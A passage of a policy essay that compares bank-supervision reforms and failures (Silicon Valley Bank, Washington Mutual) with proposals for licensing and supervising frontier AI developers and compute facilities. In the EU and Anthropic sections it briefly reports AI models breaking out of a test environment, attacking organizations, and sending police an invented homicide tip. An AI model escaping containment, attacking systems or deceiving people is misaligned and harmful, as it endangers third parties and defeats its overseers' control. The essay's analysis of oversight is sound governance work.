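| | Observation | MRA | Unsafe or unsound practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What examiners must show | A weakness | Imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, or a violation of banking law | Imprudent conduct that is likely to cause material financial harm |
| What the bank must do | Nothing | Correct the problem | Obey any order the agency issues |
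| If the bank ignores it | Examiners can't escalate for that reason alone | The agency may escalate, but the failure to correct is not in itself an unsafe practice | The agency can seek penalties |

The agencies can also issue an MRA or an order over harm that has already happened or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. "Likely" means more than possible. Some commenters wanted it to mean a chance of at least 51 percent, but the agencies refused to set any figure or time limit because nobody can measure such chances precisely. They will treat a lower level of harm as material at larger and riskier banks.

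Examiners can't require a plan in response to an observation or track whether the bank acts on it, but they can still use the underlying facts to support a rating. One commenter wanted examiners to be allowed to turn an observation into an MRA after a bank had repeatedly declined to act. The agencies decided not to allow this unless the bank or its circumstances change enough to meet the higher standard for an MRA. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners treated breaches of its interest-rate limit much as they would an observation under this rule, by giving advice the bank could decline, so the rule formalizes a practice that worked badly there.

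The part about the insurance fund is more useful to a cautious examiner. The agencies explain that a bank with poor arrangements for raising emergency cash may suffer no financial harm for years but still be more likely to fail in a crisis. That describes the problem at Signature and much of what examiners found at Silicon Valley Bank in November 2021. Those liquidity findings would probably qualify as MRAs under the new rule.

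Critics told the agencies that supervisors who wait until harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it, and that the standard neglects unlikely but severe dangers. Some also argued that weak policies and procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their supervisory experience. That reply is surprising from the FDIC, because its examiners criticized Signature's stress test and emergency funding plan years before the bank ran out of cash.

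The agencies also claimed that their standard for MRAs could have dealt with the risks behind Silicon Valley Bank's failure. They reasoned that an examiner could have called a large rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable at any time in 2022 and issued an MRA to a bank vulnerable to one. This is true, but the bank had made its costliest purchases in the first nine months of 2021. The standard might have worked then too, since the agencies say that "reasonably foreseeable" covers a range of outcomes, not just the most probable one. But the examiner would have needed "objective facts and sound reasoning" to persuade a profitable bank, and probably a skeptical vetting meeting, that rates near zero were about to rise steeply.

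The rule mostly describes when supervisors may act, whereas GAO wanted rules that would require them to act. It doesn't require an agency to escalate an MRA after a year or at any later point. The agencies had suggested requiring an MRA or enforcement action with every downgrade to 3 or below. This could have prevented a downgrade from passing without consequences, but it could also have discouraged examiners from downgrading a bank when they lacked grounds for an MRA. The agencies set the idea aside as outside the scope of the rule.

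### Whether fewer findings get more attention

The OCC and FDIC rule had been in force for four weeks when Bowman (2026) addressed the House Financial Services Committee on December 1 in *Testimony by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on supervision and regulation*. For now, the best evidence on whether this approach will work comes from banks that have already failed.

Supporters of the rule argue that examiners and bankers have limited time, and that a long list of minor findings hides the serious ones. Silicon Valley Bank's long list of findings, much of it about technology, fits this argument. The OCC also expects banks to save more than $100 million a year from having fewer MRAs. The American Action Forum, which favors the rule, says the rule's success will depend on how the agencies implement it.

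The other failures offer less support for limiting the number of findings. Short lists did not help examiners see First Republic's exposure to interest rates, or make the OTS act at Washington Mutual. Those lists were short because examiners had missed problems or softened their findings, so they show that having fewer findings isn't enough, but not what a well-chosen short list would do.

Even at Silicon Valley Bank, the long list doesn't explain why supervisors were slow to act on liquidity. They knew about the shortfall and still didn't order the bank to fix it.

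The opposing argument is that a higher bar for findings restores the burden of proof that Barr's 2023 review blamed. That burden was unwritten, but the new standards are written, so banks can cite them when they appeal. However, examiners may find a written test easier to meet than a vague sense that their superiors want more evidence, and they may act sooner if they know what they have to show. The agencies also rejected requests to require a formal burden of proof or numerical evidence.

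The new approach should make it easier for supervisors to concentrate on a bank's bonds, deposits and emergency funding, but it will make it harder for them to act against a bank mainly because it is poorly managed. Under the new standards, Silicon Valley Bank's examiners would have had to link each governance finding behind the August 2022 downgrade to a foreseeable financial loss, or offer it only as an observation.

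The OCC and the FDIC concede that the narrower standard for MRAs could delay the discovery of some risks and "in extreme cases" lead to failures. They think this is unlikely because examiners will focus more on the most important risks. The early results will probably look good whether or not they are right, because banks save money on compliance immediately, while a risk that examiners missed may not cause losses until the economy weakens. Barr similarly warned in June 2026 that deregulation in general can raise lending and profits in the short term while making a later crisis more likely, according to Orrick's *Fed Governor Barr issues warning on bank deregulation and nonbank risks* (2026).

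## What supervisors of AI computing facilities could take from this

Some researchers and campaigners have proposed that governments require companies to hold a license to operate data centers and clusters large enough to train or run the most capable AI models. Under these proposals, a supervisor could inspect the site, attach conditions to the license and revoke it if the company broke them. ControlAI, a campaign group, would also require license holders to track their hardware and check who their customers are.

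In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills draws on bank supervision to make a similar proposal for the companies that build the models. He would ban training above a set amount of computing unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff. They would start with informal guidance and, if the risks proved serious, could delay a release, require changes or revoke a license. In the abstract of his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervisors should have this much discretion only where no other kind of regulation would work, and that frontier AI is such a case.

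The bank failures support Wills's argument for access better than his argument for discretion. Examiners with access did find many of the problems. But the OTS supervised Washington Mutual much as Wills recommends, starting informally and escalating only if needed. He expects companies that cooperate to earn lighter oversight, but Washington Mutual's managers promised improvements every year. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests basing some regulators permanently in developers' offices, which might help them find problems sooner but wouldn't make them act. The OTS spent 31,500 hours examining Washington Mutual in 2007 and took no enforcement action over its lending.

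### Restrictions that start unless someone stops them

Supervisors can usually practice forbearance by doing nothing, because a finding can stay open indefinitely without a decision from anyone. A deadline rule would make forbearance require a decision. Each serious finding would carry a date and a stated restriction. If the licensee hadn't fixed the problem by that date, the restriction would apply unless a named official waived it in writing, with reasons, for a limited time.

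Banking already has both parts of this rule, but they are separate. Prompt corrective action automatically restricts a bank, but only when its capital falls. The FDIC's 2023 rule requires a written reason for waiting, but it does not impose any restrictions.

The rule would change what an official risks by waiting. Suppose the official faces the personal penalties assumed earlier for a bank examiner, 1 for a needless restriction and 4 for a missed failure. The official would then act only if the chance of disaster exceeded one in five. If the restriction starts by default, the penalty for a needless one might fall to 0.5. If a waiver carries the official's name, the penalty for a wrong waiver might rise to 8. With both changes, the official would let the restriction stand whenever the chance of disaster exceeded one in 17.

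That corrects for timidity, but officials could then refuse every waiver to protect themselves. Disputes could also shift to the earlier stage of grading findings. Washington Mutual got the OTS to lower the grade of an underwriting finding, and an examiner who knows that a serious grade may idle an expensive facility has a reason to choose a milder one. Requiring the same signature for lowering a grade as for a waiver would help when a facility presses for a lower grade. It would do little when the examiner proposes the milder grade from the start, because no one would have to sign for a reduction.

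### Testing the fix

Silicon Valley Bank twice made its reported position look better by changing an assumption, first about how long deposits would stay and then about how much cash it would need. Supervisors of a compute facility could guard against this with two rules. First, people whom the licensee neither chooses nor pays would test every fix it claims to have made to a serious problem. Second, the supervisor would keep using the old assumption until those testers had checked the new one.

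AI companies currently make many such judgments about themselves. In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that AI had sped up its research, but less than twofold. The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

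According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said that a figure above two was plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

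IndyMac and Anthropic both reported a number on the side of a threshold that suited them, though IndyMac changed its figure and Anthropic chose the more favorable description of an uncertain one. Small choices matter most near a threshold, and in both cases the company made the choice first.

METR's work also shows the limits of an outside tester without legal powers. Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR also can't order a correction. It had concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its own conclusion.

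Who pays the testers also matters. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. It quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Frontier AI also meets three conditions under which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that industries are most likely to capture their regulators: technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

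Independent testing has drawbacks. Few people can do it well, AI companies can outbid the government for them, and each tester with access to a facility is another person a thief could target. The rule on assumptions would also sometimes penalize a company for an honest correction, because its new estimate may be better than its old one. A time limit would reduce this problem by requiring the supervisor to start using the new assumption if the testers haven't rejected it within, say, 30 days.

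### One decider, and a second body that can walk in

The memorandum for Silicon Valley Bank spent almost seven months among three Federal Reserve offices and a state agency. A compute supervisor could avoid such a delay by naming one official per facility to decide on restrictions. Other offices could send advice by a set date, but the official wouldn't wait past that date to decide.

A single decision-maker can be wrong, though, or give in to pressure, as Danny Wall's board may have done over Lincoln Savings. So a second body should be able to enter any facility and read any file without asking the first. The FDIC lacked that freedom at Washington Mutual, where the OTS kept it away from the loan files. If the second body disagreed with a decision, the decision-maker would have to answer in writing within a few days. The licensee would have to do some work twice, and more people would know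 its secrets.

The European Commission's handling of OpenAI and Anthropic is the first live test of escalation under an AI law. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate and restrict general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3 percent of yearly sales. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had attacked three organizations during testing. The Commission's AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as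 probes loom* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg story. A Commission spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies.

If the Commission opens proceedings in December, it will do so about five months after OpenAI's disclosure and four months after getting its powers. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors took more than nine months after their liquidity findings to downgrade the bank. But opening an investigation doesn't restrict anything, so it will be more useful to compare the time taken to impose the first binding measure, if there is one.

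The Commission may also lack the power it needs. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers who doubt that the law applies are right, the Commission is in a position similar to FINMA's, and a deadline would not help it.

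US proposals differ mainly in who could stop a model:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 | The federal government, with the Commerce Department as overseer | The model is risky |
| Bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu | The Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies |
| Draft circulated by Anthropic | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |

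The second row comes from Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The other two are based mainly on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Anthropic's draft bill requires several steps between finding a risk and halting a model. Evaluators who find an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to build its own detailed case. A judge would decide without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and could halt the model for 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). No other federal agency could suspend a model, even if Commerce were slow to act.

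The 72-hour limit also wouldn't fix slow detection. In October Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide during a test, and the police complained that the company took two months to detect and report it.

The larger problem is the word "imminent". When examiners criticized Silicon Valley Bank's emergency funding in November 2021, the run was 16 months away, and nobody could have shown a judge that it was about to happen. A court order of this kind might stop a disaster in the last days before it happens, but a supervisor couldn't use it during the long period when the problem is still easy to fix. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, that the draft leaves out some of what the company would like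 to become law.

### One open finding on two calendars

Suppose examiners notify a licensee on March 1, 2027 that a contractor with an ordinary account can copy a model's weights out of the facility without anyone's approval. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it.) The licensee soon reports the problem fixed, but it has only reclassified contractors as trusted staff. The danger no longer appears in its risk assessment, though contractors can still copy the weights.

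| Step | At Silicon Valley Bank's pace | Under a deadline rule |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor sends the finding | March 1, 2027 | March 1, 2027 |
| Licensee's plan is due | May 30, 2027 | March 31, 2027 |
| Licensee's fix is due | No fixed date | April 30, 2027 |
| Outsiders test the fix | Planned for mid-2028 | May 10, 2027; they copy out a dummy file |
| First consequence | December 14, 2027: a lower rating | May 15, 2027: contractors lose access |
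| Next consequence | July 6, 2028: an informal agreement, still in draft | June 14, 2027: no new large training runs |

The middle column uses the actual intervals from Silicon Valley Bank's supervision. The bank had 90 days to answer its governance findings. Supervisors downgraded it 288 days after the liquidity findings, and it closed 205 days later with the memorandum unfinished. On that timeline, the hypothetical licensee's contractors can still copy the weights 493 days after the finding, whereas under the deadline rule they lose access after 75 days.

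If the licensee repairs the accounts and passes a second test on June 9, contractors get their access back and the ban on training runs does not take effect.

In a real case, the licensee might dispute the test, or the contractors might run a cooling system that the facility needs. The named official could then waive the restriction for 30 days at a time. Three waivers in a row would delay it only until August 13, four months before the lower rating in the other column, and each would come with a signed explanation. But the rule depends on examiners finding the problem in the first row. Both columns would be empty if the examiners had never looked at contractors' accounts, just as First Republic's examiners never saw how unusual the bank had become.

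### Where banks are a poor guide

Every US bank reports its capital under broadly the same rules. Reported capital falls late and managers can manipulate it, but Congress could still base a law on it. AI has no agreed equivalent. The US bills set thresholds for the number of computing operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁵ in Anthropic's draft, which also has a revenue test of $500 million, and above 10²⁶ in the FRONTIER Act, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). These thresholds determine which developers the law covers, but they don't measure whether a facility is safe.

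More direct measures are still too uncertain to use as a legal trigger. METR's main analysis of one composite test score found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, but as Brinsa notes, different assumptions about the difficulty of tasks move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Whether a trigger set at 2 went off would have depended on which assumption the supervisor chose. This is a reason to attach deadlines instead to specific findings, such as whether a contractor can copy a file, which testers can establish without agreeing on how dangerous the model is.

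There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than banks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as an advantage, because the government can monitor a small number of firms without a huge increase in staff. Each facility could have a full supervisory team. But a supervisor with four licensees can't learn much by comparing them, and comparison with other large banks would have exposed First Republic's problems. There are also too few developers to estimate how often an open finding leads to disaster, as researchers can with thousands of banks and hundreds of failures. If four licensees of equal size paid for their supervisor, each would supply 25 percent of its budget. Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 percent of the OTS's fees, and critics thought that was too much.

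AI also changes faster than a bank's balance sheet usually does. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. It could finish nearly ten of these runs in the 288 days that Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors took to lower its rating. If models are improving twice as fast as before, they now improve as much during a 16-month delay as they used to in 32 months.

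The strongest reason to act sooner than bank supervisors do is that some of the harm may be permanent. When a bank fails, the FDIC can repay insured depositors and often sells the branches over a weekend, but nobody can recall stolen model weights once thieves have copied them. Bank regulators have also had many failures to learn from, and Congress required prompt corrective action only after the savings and loan crisis. If compute supervisors learn the same way, the failures they learn from may do harm that can't be undone.

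Fear of publicity is a weaker excuse for delay at compute facilities than at banks. An IndyMac examiner worried that a public order would make it harder for the thrift to raise capital, and a downgrade during a run can push a bank into failure. Customers can't empty a compute facility in two days as depositors can empty a bank. Publicity carries a different danger for facilities, because thieves could use news of a security flaw to find it. A supervisor might therefore announce a restriction immediately and explain it after the facility fixes the flaw.

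### The case against quick triggers

Most warnings about banks precede no failure, and there is no reason to expect a compute supervisor's warnings to predict harm much better. In the invented case, suppose that one such finding in 20 would lead to a theft if left open, and that a restriction always prevents it. A halt to new training runs might cost $10 million a day. At 25 days each, 20 halts would cost $5 billion to prevent one theft, so they would be worth it only if a theft did more damage than that. Cutting off contractors might cost $200,000 a day, or $100 million for the same 20 findings, which is why the calendar puts that restriction first. The missing statistics matter because nobody knows whether the real share of findings that would lead to a theft is one in 20 or one in 2,000.

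Needless restrictions would also do wider harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that compliance costs slow innovation and that strict rules could push AI companies to countries with looser ones, where the supervisor could not see them. The paper still tentatively suggested that rules aimed at a small set of AI systems could support useful innovation. Wills would also hold off on rigid rules for now, because the technology may soon make them irrelevant. A deadline is less likely than a technical standard to become irrelevant, because it sets when the supervisor must act but leaves open what counts as a good repair.

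Due process is the more serious objection. Bot Mutiny recounts that in the summer of 2026 the US government imposed export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models, after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls" with the company's executives. A company in that position has good reason to want a judge involved. Wills also counts arbitrary decisions among the main dangers of giving supervisors discretion. A published deadline with a stated restriction is more predictable than a phone call, but a licensee can still face the restriction because its examiners got the facts wrong.

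Anthropic's draft deals with this by sending every halt through a court, which must consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone, Hashim reports. Adding that requirement would be simple. When the court reviews a measure could also depend on what the measure is. A judge could hear an appeal against a narrow restriction, such as cutting off the contractors' access, within days while the restriction stayed in force. Shutting down a whole facility could require the judge's approval first, except while a theft is under way.
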